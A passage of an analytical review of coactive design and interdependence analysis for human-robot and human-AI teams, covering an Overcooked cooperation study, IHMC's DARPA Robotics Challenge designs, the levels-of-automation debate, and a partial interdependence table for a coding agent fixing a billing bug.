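A team's score can hide poor cooperation whenever one partner is able to carry the other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore devised a way to count cooperation directly. They describe each action in a standard planning notation, by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier one creates a condition that the later one needs:

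add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the giver's action and *a*ᵢ is the receiver's later action. If one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the pair counts, because the second chef needed an onion to be there.

The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up as part of the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup. It also must not return to the giver unchanged or go to a receiver who has already held it in the same state, so two chefs who pass an onion back and forth score nothing.

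The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play Overcooked with four software agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one kitchen the players had to pass items to each other to make soup, while in the other either player could make it alone. The table gives averages for the games with people. An ignored offer is an item that the human put down for possible use by the agent but the agent did not take.

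| Agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive handoffs | Offers ignored | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive handoffs | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

When cooperation was required, teams with more constructive handoffs also earned higher rewards (*r* = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the correlation was weak when cooperation was optional (*r* = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that an agent can earn a high reward without really cooperating. In coactive design terms, these agents managed hard (required) interdependence tolerably and soft (optional) interdependence badly.

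The strong correlation is less informative than it looks. In the kitchen that required cooperation, every agent's average reward is almost exactly five times its number of handoffs. If each soup needs the same number of items passed across, reward and handoffs would almost have to rise together. The percentages of ignored offers may also be too high, because a player sometimes puts an onion down just to free her hands.

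The weak correlation matters more. It may mean that the score misses something valuable, as Biswas and colleagues believe, or that passing onions didn't help much in that kitchen. Their measure also covers only actions that set up a partner's next action, so it would not count the progress updates and warnings that made up so much of the talk in Blocks World.

The researchers then retrained three of the agents with a reward for cooperation, adding 0.3 times the number of constructive handoffs to the usual reward. Handoffs rose steadily while task performance stayed about the same. This shows that agents can learn to cooperate more, but the researchers did not test the retrained agents with people, who might not have found them easier to work with.

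Newer agents seem to be better partners. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three agents. They earned the most with the one that infers its partner's intention and rated it the most predictable. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people reported less workload with a new agent than with an alternative and found it more adaptive. The ignored offers in the 2025 study may therefore reflect how those four agents were trained more than they reflect trained agents in general.

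Games that pair one person with one machine are also a narrow sample of joint work. Results from a two-player cooking game may not carry over to a control room with six operators, where a message that helps one person can interrupt another.

### The missing comparison of design methods

No published experiment appears to have compared designers who used the interdependence analysis table with designers who used another method. The available evidence is a series of applications. Calvert and colleagues charted two subtasks for their humanoid robot, approaching a task and opening a door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, credits coactive design with motivating its interfaces for creating and supervising a robot's behaviour. Neither included a comparison group of engineers working on the same robot without the method.

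A fair test would be expensive. An experimenter would have to give many design teams the same robot, task and number of hours, have a randomly chosen half use the table, build every design, and try each one with operators who didn't know where it came from. Comparing only two designs would not be enough, however many operators took part, because one team might have had better engineers.

A smaller experiment could test only the first step, finding the problems. The experimenter would describe an existing system with known flaws to two groups of engineers, ask one group to fill in the table and the other to use a function allocation method, and count the flaws each group found. The humanoid robot Nadia would be a good case because its developers have already used their charts to identify two missing functions. If engineers without the table noticed those gaps as often and as quickly, the table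 would be hard to justify for that purpose.

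## Evidence from the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Nobody has compared design methods in an experiment, but IHMC has used coactive design in public competition. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its Robotics Challenge from 2012 to 2015 to encourage work on robots for disasters such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The robots would do basic jobs, such as closing valves, in places people could not go. Matthew Johnson, the lead author of the coactive design papers, was on IHMC's team.

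| Phase | Task | IHMC's place |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, June 2013 | Control a simulated humanoid robot as it drives a car, crosses rough ground and connects a hose | First |
| Trials, December 2013 | Attempt eight separate tasks with a real robot, with 30 minutes for each | Second |
| Finals, June 2015 | Complete eight tasks within an hour | Second |

The operators could not see the robots directly, and DARPA limited how much data they could exchange with the robots, partly to encourage autonomy. In the virtual phase, the network also added a delay of at least half a second. Johnson and colleagues say that IHMC was willing to use more data and accept the penalty so that its operators could take a larger part in the work. The penalty was small. IHMC's bandwidth score was 95, compared with 99 for the team that used the least data among the top nine.

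### The hose task

One task in the virtual phase required a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. Johnson and colleagues published their interdependence analysis table for picking up the hose, with either the robot or the remote operator as performer. Four parts of the job led to different design choices.

| Part of the job | Robot | Operator | Design choice |
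|---|---|---|---|
| Take the footsteps | Able | Can do little to help with balance, because of the delay | Make the walking software reliable without help |
| Recognize the hose | Unable | Finds it easy | Leave it to the operator |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, and let each help the other |
| Check the grasp | Unable | Able, with a good enough view | Build that view |

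Walking was critical because an operator whose view lags by half a second can't keep the robot upright after a bad step. Johnson and colleagues say this led the team to put a lot of effort into the walking software.

The team could have written software to recognize the hose, but teams had only nine months to prepare, and it judged that the software would never be as reliable as the operator. That judgement was reasonable in 2013. In late 2025, a robot at IHMC found and picked up a mustard bottle automatically, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, so a table made today might well rate the robot differently.

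For positioning the hand, the table lists both the robot and the operator as yellow (not fully reliable) and each as able to make the other more reliable. The operator could tell the robot where the hose was, and the interface could make the robot's arm easier for her to steer. The team supported both approaches so that if the robot put its hand in the wrong place, the operator could try positioning it herself.

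A designer using function allocation would probably also have made the first two choices. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team's final report, even describes walking as a division of labour in which the operator does all the planning and the robot does all the balancing. But the software still helped the operator plan by colouring each footstep according to how risky it looked, so she could move the risky ones before the robot took them.

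### Virtual objects and arm previews

The robot couldn't recognize the hose, so the operator showed it where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the real one, either in the live video or in a three-dimensional model built from the robot's sensor data. The robot then used the virtual hose to work out where to stand and how to reach.

The virtual hose also made an otherwise hidden error observable to the operator. As the robot's estimate of its own position became less accurate, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen. The operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back, which met the requirement for directability. Operators made 34 such corrections in the five hose runs. Johnson and colleagues think the team could easily have lost a run by ignoring the drift.

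The robot's arm had six joints, and people found it hard to tell which positions it could reach. The team therefore displayed a virtual arm that the operator could drag into place before the real one moved. The virtual arm turned green if the robot could reach the position and red if it couldn't, so the operator could use one tool to observe the arm's limits, predict its movement and direct it.

Operators used the virtual arm for 99% of their arm commands and set joints individually for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without individual joint control. A team that looked only at how often operators used each control might have removed it. This is good evidence for keeping a second way to do a task, even one that people seldom use.

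The operator had to see the hose to check a grasp, but the robot's hand hid it from the robot's head camera. She could instead view the three-dimensional model from any angle. Operators changed this view an average of 34 times per run and gave 87% of their commands through it rather than through the head camera's view.

These counts show that operators relied on the features, but not that coactive design was necessary to invent them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have thought of them without it. Other teams built similar tools. MIT's operators worked with virtual objects that they fitted to sensor data, and at the trials the operators of NASA's Valkyrie robot lined up a virtual template with a sensor scan to help the robot turn a valve.

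### Automating the grasp

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. The first version recorded the commands from a successful attempt and played them back. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its grasp, and the automation had removed the operator's chance to check it.

The second version played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each action before the robot carried it out, so she could now check the grasp. But if the hand was in the wrong place, she could only abort and record a new script.

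In the third version, she could also change the next action, repeat it or skip it. Each recorded command appeared on the screen as if she had just entered it. The script stored movements relative to the virtual hose, so she could adjust them to a new position by moving the virtual hose.

During the five hose runs, the team used an average of ten scripts per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operators paused scripts nine times to check on them and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures by retrying, making adjustments or doing the job another way.

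The recoveries mattered a great deal. If each script independently had an 84% chance of working, ten scripts in a row would all work only about one time in six. IHMC still scored 19 of the 20 points on the hose task.

This episode comes closest to the experiment missing from the laboratory work, because the team made the script observable and predictable before making it directable. However, Johnson and colleagues give counts only for the final version, and the engineers presumably learned other things about grasping hoses in the meantime.

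It is also uncertain how much the table helped. Johnson and colleagues point out that it indicated what could go wrong, since it rated the robot as unable to check its grasp. But the team automated the grasp and changed course after what they call "many frustrating failures". They don't say whether they had filled in that cell before writing the first script, so the table may have contained a warning that the engineers didn't act on, or it may only have explained the failure afterwards.

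### Results in the three phases

IHMC won the virtual phase with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) came second with 39, and MIT third with 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as WPI's, so fewer falls do not explain its lead over WPI. In one walking run it fell on a hill, got up and still earned full marks.

IHMC reports that its team earned all 20 points for walking and 19 for the hose, but only 13 for driving. In the first driving run, the robot's arm got stuck in the back of the car and the team ran out of time. In another run, the car left the road on a sharp bend and had to back away from a building. The automatic method of selecting reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position, but the operator could see the problem and put the car in reverse another way.

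In the trials, the team had to cope with noisy sensors, fragile hands and a poorly calibrated arm. It decided from the start not to attempt driving, and it had no time to practise the ladder and scored nothing on it. The robot also fell during the valve task. The team knew that squatting pushed the robot's knees to their limits and that the right knee was faulty, but the operators forgot to stand it up before making it walk. A timely warning from the robot is the kind of soft help that coactive design is meant to identify.

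IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day of the finals. It first fell at the cinder blocks, after the operators ordered a long step down without choosing the settings it required. It fell again on the stairs, where the team was rushing, the code had a bug, and the robot was swaying, perhaps because of damage from the first fall. It scored seven of eight points that day. The next day it went more slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three of the 23 teams completed all eight within the hour. The South Korean team KAIST was faster and won.

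Such a ranking depends partly on luck. A team that succeeded at each task 90% of the time would complete all eight in a single run 43% of the time, assuming independent failures, and each team had only two runs. IHMC says its success rate in practice was above 80% for every task.

Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) review all three phases of the challenge in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. They credit refinements to coactive design with helping the designers connect theory to software and data, and focus limited resources on the most critical problems. They also say the schedule limited how much they could experiment. Their evidence therefore comes mostly from observing their own work under pressure, without a second version of the system for comparison.

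### What else could explain the results

Johnson and colleagues say that the IHMC team directed its effort towards walking because of the table. IHMC's final report gives other reasons for tackling walking first: the team's strength in walking algorithms, the simulation tools it already had, and the poor state of DARPA's simulator. Both accounts can be true, but a group of walking specialists probably didn't need the table to know that keeping a humanoid robot from falling was essential.

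The team also trained hard. Anyone could try out as an operator for the virtual phase, but candidates had to score full marks reliably and pass again whenever the software changed. The engineers built practice courses with steeper hills, stickier mud and a heavier hose. In the finals, one person controlled the robot while a co-pilot read from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice, and two others planned the run. IHMC credits the co-pilot with preventing many failures. Pilots have used checklists for decades without coactive design, though this arrangement could also be called good design for interdependence among people.

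Johnson and colleagues also argue that the method saved development time by steering the team away from complex perception and planning. This was true of recognizing the hose but less so of driving. IHMC developed two algorithms for autonomous driving but could not get them ready for the contest, so its operators steered with the arrow keys.

Every team in the virtual phase controlled the same simulated robot, so hardware can't explain the result. That makes the 13-point lead IHMC's strongest result, although the design method, the walking software and the training could each have contributed to it. In the finals, teams brought different robots. KAIST's could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it much less likely to fall. IHMC had the best result of the teams using Atlas, but MIT and WPI-CMU, a joint team from WPI and Carnegie Mellon, each completed seven tasks with the same model. WPI-CMU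 did so without falling, partly because its own safeguards could detect a likely fall and stop the robot.

IHMC's walking software wasn't ready in time to qualify for the trials, so the team connected its interface to the controller that Boston Dynamics supplied with Atlas, and qualified. This suggests that the interface was useful even without that software, although qualifying is a much lower standard than second place.

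In an independent study of the 2013 trials, Holly Yanco, Adam Norton and others found that teams with more automation and fewer operators tended to perform better. This challenges IHMC's deliberate reliance on its operators, but it doesn't refute coactive design, which allows as much automation as the partners can keep track of. Teams with better engineers may also have both automated more and performed better. IHMC itself added computer vision for the finals because of the time and bandwidth limits. For example, its robot used a checkerboard pattern on the car's hood to work out its position in the car. The team later said its ultimate goal was to complete all the tasks autonomously.

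In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) reached a conclusion closer to IHMC's. They correlated each team's methods of interaction with its task attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams that balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's performed better, as did teams that combined data from several sensors in displays with different frames of reference. IHMC's two views, one from the robot's head and one from any angle, are displays of this kind. The study supports that sort of interface, but a team could arrive at one by many design methods.

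Outsiders did not necessarily see anything new in IHMC's approach. The Robot Report described it as a "sliding scale of autonomy" that let the operator take over when the robot seemed stuck, which is close to the adjustable autonomy that coactive design was meant to improve on. Tony Stentz, whose Carnegie Mellon team came third with a similar approach, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that "the robot does what the robot's good at" and the human does likewise. Fitts proposed dividing work this way in 1951. If Stentz's team thought in those terms and also completed all eight tasks, coactive design was not the only way to build a good human-robot team.

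In the same article, DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, said that the robots' automation was still quite limited. The contest therefore can't show how the method would compare on much more capable machines.

Many of the teams in the finals later described what had gone wrong for them. From these accounts and other observations, researchers concluded that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve performance, through practice and through software that detects mistakes. They also expected large gains from sensors better than human senses. An interdependence analysis could lead a designer to either remedy, especially software that catches the operator's mistakes, because there the machine supports the human. But IHMC's team had used coactive design for years, and its robot still fell at the cinder blocks because the team did not realize that the step down needed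 different settings.

### Humanoid behaviours in 2026

Duncan Calvert, IHMC's co-pilot at the finals, spent the following decade at the institute developing software for humanoid robots. His 2026 thesis, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, names coactive design, behaviour trees and NASA's virtual templates as the software's three foundations. It lists observability, predictability and directability among 20 desirable characteristics, alongside speed, reliability and ease of debugging.

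The software develops the idea behind the editable hose script. An operator builds a behaviour from a sequence of actions, previews it, and can change it while the system is running. Calvert tested whether the behaviours were fast and whether operators could quickly create them and adapt them to new jobs.

Opening doors was the main test. In 2021 an Atlas with a pre-programmed behaviour took 106 seconds to get through a pull door. In 2024 the humanoid robot Nadia went through a push-bar door in 14 seconds. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a robot can keep walking as it pushes a door open but has to stay clear of one that it pulls.

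In 2026 a Unitree H1-2, a commercial humanoid, opened a pull door 32 times in a row in about five minutes. In two tests, one with a push door and one with a pull door, IHMC's newer robot, Alex, walked up to the door and opened it in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 attempts. These results are impressive for humanoid robots, but the samples are small. At 95% confidence, 32 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, and 11 in a row with a rate of up to about 24%. The tests also stopped once the door was open. When Nadia attempted three complete passages in a row in 2024, it fell after opening the third door.

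To measure how quickly people could create behaviours, Calvert timed several sessions in which operators built a door behaviour from scratch. He also timed adaptations, including one in which operators mirrored a behaviour for a right-hand door in the laboratory and adjusted it for a left-hand door in the break room. The times exclude the gaps between sessions, so they measure the work a behaviour takes rather than how soon it would be ready.

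The thesis also describes a test in which a person kept disrupting Nadia's attempts to open a door. Nadia retried five times and got through. Alex's behaviour for a pull door also includes retries, and has the robot wait if someone is blocking the doorway. In the 2013 hose task, the operators had to notice when a script failed and decide how to recover. By 2026, operators could build some of those recoveries into the robot's behaviour beforehand.

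## Whether interdependence analysis replaces function allocation

IHMC's competition results don't show whether designers can do without function allocation, because at least one rival team succeeded by giving the robot and the human the tasks each did best. Researchers also argued about this directly in the March 2018 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which published an article on levels of automation by David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, with commentaries from supporters and critics of the idea.

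### Repairing levels or abandoning them

Kaber wanted to repair levels of automation. According to EE World, his article listed existing criticisms, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". He also acknowledged that experiments on levels often produce conflicting results. He proposed adding to each level a description of how people are likely to perform in normal operation and when something goes wrong. As an example, he rewrote the car industry's levels of driving automation and gave the driver more to do at level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions. His best argument was the practical one that designers have to decide what to automate, and he was reluctant to discard their existing guide before someone produced a better one.

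Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich objected that levels of automation let people compare finished systems but don't guide the design of new ones. Suppose an experiment shows that drivers recover faster from a failure when a parking system waits for approval (level 5) than when it parks first and then tells them (level 7). An engineer who chooses level 5 still has to work out what the car should show the driver before she approves, and what she can change. The objection is strong on such details, but the experiment did guide one design decision, the choice of level 5.

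Such experiments may not predict anything outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, wrote that human-factors models had been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They also described two industries that had tried levels and given up on them. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation, then dropped the rigid definitions because pilots use the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels at five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber had suggested that the modelling of levels was still in its infancy, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied that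 this early stage had already lasted 65 years.

Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended levels of automation but claimed less for them. Endsley treats the level as one design choice among several, including the design of the interface. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describe a conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely operators are to notice critical information and take over when needed. If she is right, a designer can't settle the interface without also considering how much the machine does. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

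Thomas Sheridan, who devised the ten levels with Verplank, doubted that anyone could make a science of function allocation. He expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarizes a debate he organized in 1997 on whether allocation can ever be rational. David Woods, who soon afterward became a leading critic of Fitts's list, spoke for the side that said it could.

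Sheridan's doubt also applies to coactive design. Its developers admit that choosing a mechanism is largely an art, and they can't calculate the best design from a finished interdependence analysis table.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) responded to the commentaries by proposing that most of their methods could be used in the same project. He recommended using levels of automation at the concept stage to identify feasible allocations, and coactive design later, during detailed design and prototype testing. He pointed out that coactive design requires data on what each party can do and on the planned workflow, which a team may not have at the start.

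This compromise is sensible about data but gives up coactive design's main principle, that interdependence should shape the automation from the beginning. If a team chooses an allocation first, it may commit to a route planner that keeps no alternatives and discover the problem in the later analysis, when it is expensive to fix. Using levels of automation doesn't avoid the shortage of data either. A rough interdependence table at the concept stage, with the doubtful ratings marked, would be a better start than Kaber's sequence.

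### The evidence for levels

The best evidence for levels of automation is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They ranked the versions of the system in each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if it did more of a given kind of work or helped with a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

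They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 for performance would mean that people always did better with more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
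| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Wickens and his co-authors call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon might operate faster with a system that guides her more, but have more trouble if the guidance is wrong. The first three results in the table were statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly missed significance.

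The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the more automated version helped choose or carry out actions and the less automated one only helped people understand the situation. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing actions. The advice is plausible, but according to the figures for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a failure.

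Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. The correlations show how consistently performance changed but not by how much, so a designer can't use them to calculate whether a faster routine is worth a slower recovery.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four and found no consistent pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

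Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, with varying degrees of help from software. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and there was no sign of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

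Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve that didn't close. The software that helped the crews kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness showed whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current readings.
- The operators' own ratings did indicate that more automation left them further out of the loop.
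- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare performance after the failure with.

The first objection is the most damaging. A crew dealing with a stuck valve may well benefit from software that does more, as long as the software works, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice.

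In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because real accidents often begin when a faulty sensor gives false readings to a control system that is otherwise working as designed. This point is useful for coactive design because an operator may need to see the sensor reading a machine acts on, as well as the action.

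Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work, and they reasonably called the question open. One disputed experiment can't overturn the pattern, but the results come mostly from students, so a control-room designer can't rely on them.

### Why this doesn't settle the dispute

The lumberjack effect fits the claim that autonomous machines harm teamwork because they are opaque. An operator who can't follow what her machine is doing will be less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the machine fails, and the meta-analysis found both.

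Onnasch and her colleagues suggest a different cause, that choosing actions yourself helps you keep track of them. If so, even an excellent display would not fully make up for taking the choice away. They found no relationship between differences in displays and their results, but they had too few studies for a convincing test. Slides from NASA's engineering academy, however, state that transparency can reduce the problems that follow a failure.

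An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people either more or less automation, making it either silent or observable, and then causing it to fail. If most of the harm comes from opacity, making the automation observable should remove most of the difference between more and less automation. If the harm comes from people no longer making the choices themselves, the difference should remain. A designer would respond to the first result by improving the display and to the second by leaving more choices to the human.

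The two bodies of research also cover different situations. The meta-analysis measured what happens after automation fails, while the Blocks World agent got in its partner's way without ever failing. A designer could accept both findings, using the degree of automation to judge how bad a failure might be and the interdependence table to decide what the partners need from each other when nothing has failed.

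### Turning the table into an allocation

The coactive design table starts much as function allocation does, with a list of tasks and ratings of each party, although coactive design researchers present it as an alternative. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) used the table for function allocation. They replaced the colours with numbers, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and added up each team member's scores.

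Their example was a simulated maze with four software agents. The table below gives their ratings for the agents as performers.

| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Reading across the rows gives an allocation in which the collector should gather the tokens and the neutral agent should help the others. Baber and colleagues say that the method "in a sense" follows Fitts's list, with the advantage that it also covers whether an agent needs assistance or can give it.

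They are right about the performer columns, but the totals are less useful. Baber and colleagues suggest that an agent with a low total may be less flexible. However, the collector and the neutral agent both score 9, even though only one of them can gather tokens.

Their supporter scores have a bigger problem. Help that the performer can't work without gets a 1 and help that only saves time gets a 3, so adding the scores would rank a partner who is essential below one who isn't.

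The maze also contains a dependency that no score captures. A red square is a token for the collector but a trap for the leader, so if the collector reports only "red square ahead", the leader has to know that this means a trap. Baber and colleagues point out that the agents need some way to translate, which in coactive design would be an observability requirement.

Designers can always get an allocation from an interdependence table by picking the strongest performer in each row, but they can't reconstruct the table from the allocation. Suppose a worker reads damaged labels perfectly and two models of warehouse robot read them unreliably. Under Fitts's method, the worker gets the job in both cases. But one robot can turn a box so that the label faces her, so it needs a way to tell when she wants a box turned. The other robot can't do this, so there is no such relationship to support.

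The table also keeps the reverse arrangement available. If the worker falls behind, the robot could read the labels and send her only the ones it reads with low confidence. An allocation that names one owner per task gives the designer no reason to build that connection. Neelam Naikar made a related criticism in the 2018 special issue, which Kaber summarizes as saying that levels of automation describe who does what, while a designer who wants flexibility has to know who *can* do what.

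Newer allocation methods have moved towards interdependence analysis. Baber and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Emilie Roth and others that describes allocation as exploring trade-offs among alternative arrangements. Roth's approach includes a step that examines interdependencies between people and automation. If function allocation includes that step, much of the dispute is about names. The interdependence analysis table then replaces Fitts's list for analysing the work, but the team still has to decide who will normally do each job.

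### Responsibility, authority and staffing

That decision requires information that isn't in the table. Suppose software recommends a drug dose and a nurse must approve it. The nurse's supporter cell is orange because the software needs her permission. The colour doesn't show whether she, the hospital or the manufacturer will be held responsible for a wrong dose. If the hospital holds her responsible, the design must give her enough time and information to check the recommendation.

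Baber and colleagues suggest that people and machines in such a team share accountability for its failures. This may describe well how a failure happens, since several parties usually contribute. But because software can't pay compensation, a court or a hospital still has to decide which person or organization compensates the patient.

The table also doesn't show which party has authority when two capable parties disagree. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) recommends that the human should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons. But a general rule doesn't cover every case. A pilot has to know in advance which to obey if her collision-avoidance system signals her to climb while a controller tells her to descend. The table may record the help she gets from both in the same colour.

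The ten-level scale distinguishes between a machine that needs approval, one that allows a veto, and one that acts and reports afterwards. The last two could look identical in an interdependence table, because in both cases the human might be able to catch the machine's mistakes. A designer could fix this by writing in each row who may approve, veto or override the action.

Staffing depends on how often the partners need each other and for how long, but the colours in an interdependence analysis table don't show how often. If a robot asks for help six times an hour and each request takes two minutes, it uses 12 minutes of an operator's time per hour. Five such robots would take up the whole hour, and requests would queue whenever two came at once.

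While developing plans for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning faced the question of whether the automation should communicate with one operator or the whole crew, and whether it should appear to them as many agents or one. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. An interdependence table with a column for each role could show which operators need information from the automation, but not whether the others would benefit from overhearing it.

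Finally, a table with several workable paths doesn't determine which one the team should take at a given moment. Adaptive automation is meant to make that choice. It could take the paths from the table, but it would still need a rule for choosing among them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed the research and found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. There was less research on whether it helps operators notice and recover from failures, but the results were positive. These findings are more encouraging than the coactive design researchers' criticism of such systems would suggest.

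Baber and colleagues propose including trust in that rule. If teammates distrust the most capable agent, the team might do better with the next most capable one. The agents adjust their trust during the mission, and an agent could negotiate an allocation with the others it affects. Baber and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulation but don't test it with people.

Matthew Johnson and Jurriaan van Diggelen developed another tool, Team Design Patterns, that covers some of these gaps. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the patterns as simple diagrams of how a team structures its roles, responsibilities and coordination. A designer could use the interdependence table to find the possible arrangements and a diagram to record the one she chose.

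### Tools or teammates

Some critics reject the idea of teamwork with machines altogether. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control. In his view, calling a computer a teammate encourages designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently, and it obscures people's responsibility for the results.

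Shneiderman, however, agrees with coactive design researchers about levels of automation. He considers a single scale misleading because a system can be highly automated and also give people a lot of control. A phone camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure but shows the photographer the picture before she takes it. In coactive design terms, the camera is highly capable, observable and directable.

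The National Academies report defends the team idea. Endsley chaired its committee, which included three other contributors to the 2018 special issue. The committee found "significant value" in considering the human and AI as a team, because this draws attention to how their roles interact and to the importance of communication and coordination. It said that teams would do better than people or AI systems working alone only if people could understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

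Most of those conditions apply equally to a tool. A carpenter has to predict what her saw will do and be able to stop it. The committee's strongest argument is that designers who think about a team are more likely to consider communication. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of designers the same problem and describing the machine as a teammate to only one group.

Jamieson and Skraaning also criticize levels of automation, but they don't recommend replacing them with teamwork. They warn that focusing on any single concept, including teamwork or trust, can rule out good designs. For example, a nuclear plant might need a better alarm or a simpler valve more than a cooperative machine.

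Early in coactive design research, Johnson and colleagues took the teammate view, writing in 2011 of machines that would function "less like tools and more like teammates". But their method doesn't depend on that view. The table records what each party can do and how it could help, and a column can stand for an algorithm or a display, which nobody would call a teammate. The method also requires machines to respond to people, but a machine can do that without being a teammate. For example, a car that sounds a chime when the driver unbuckles her seat belt detects what she did and uses the chime to direct her.

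Dropping the teammate metaphor would probably help operators. An operator who is told that the robot is her teammate may expect it to warn her about any danger it detects, when its engineers programmed it to report only two or three.

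## Interdependence analysis applied to language-model agents

Johnson and colleagues designed the interdependence analysis table for robots and their operators. Many people now work instead with software agents, language models that can use tools such as a web browser or command line. In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, Stefik (2024) judged that AI systems still fell short of the ten challenges for machine team players set out in 2004. Coding agents have since become able to do most parts of a programming job, so they are a good test of the method's premise that teamwork matters more as machines improve.

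### A table for fixing a bug

Suppose a customer reports that an invoice total is a cent too high, and a developer works with a coding agent to fix the billing program. The table below, made for this report, uses the colours of the 2014 table and covers both team alternatives. Merging a patch means adding it to the program's shared code.

| Part of the job | Agent performs | Developer supports | Developer performs | Agent supports |
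|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | Yellow: may lack the customer's data | Yellow: can supply it | Green | Green: tries many invoices quickly |
| Find the cause | Green | Green: may remember a recent change | Yellow: may miss it in a large program | Yellow: can search all the code |
| Choose a fix | Yellow: may not know which rounding rule applies | Yellow: knows or can find out | Yellow: may overlook side effects | Yellow: can list what each fix affects |
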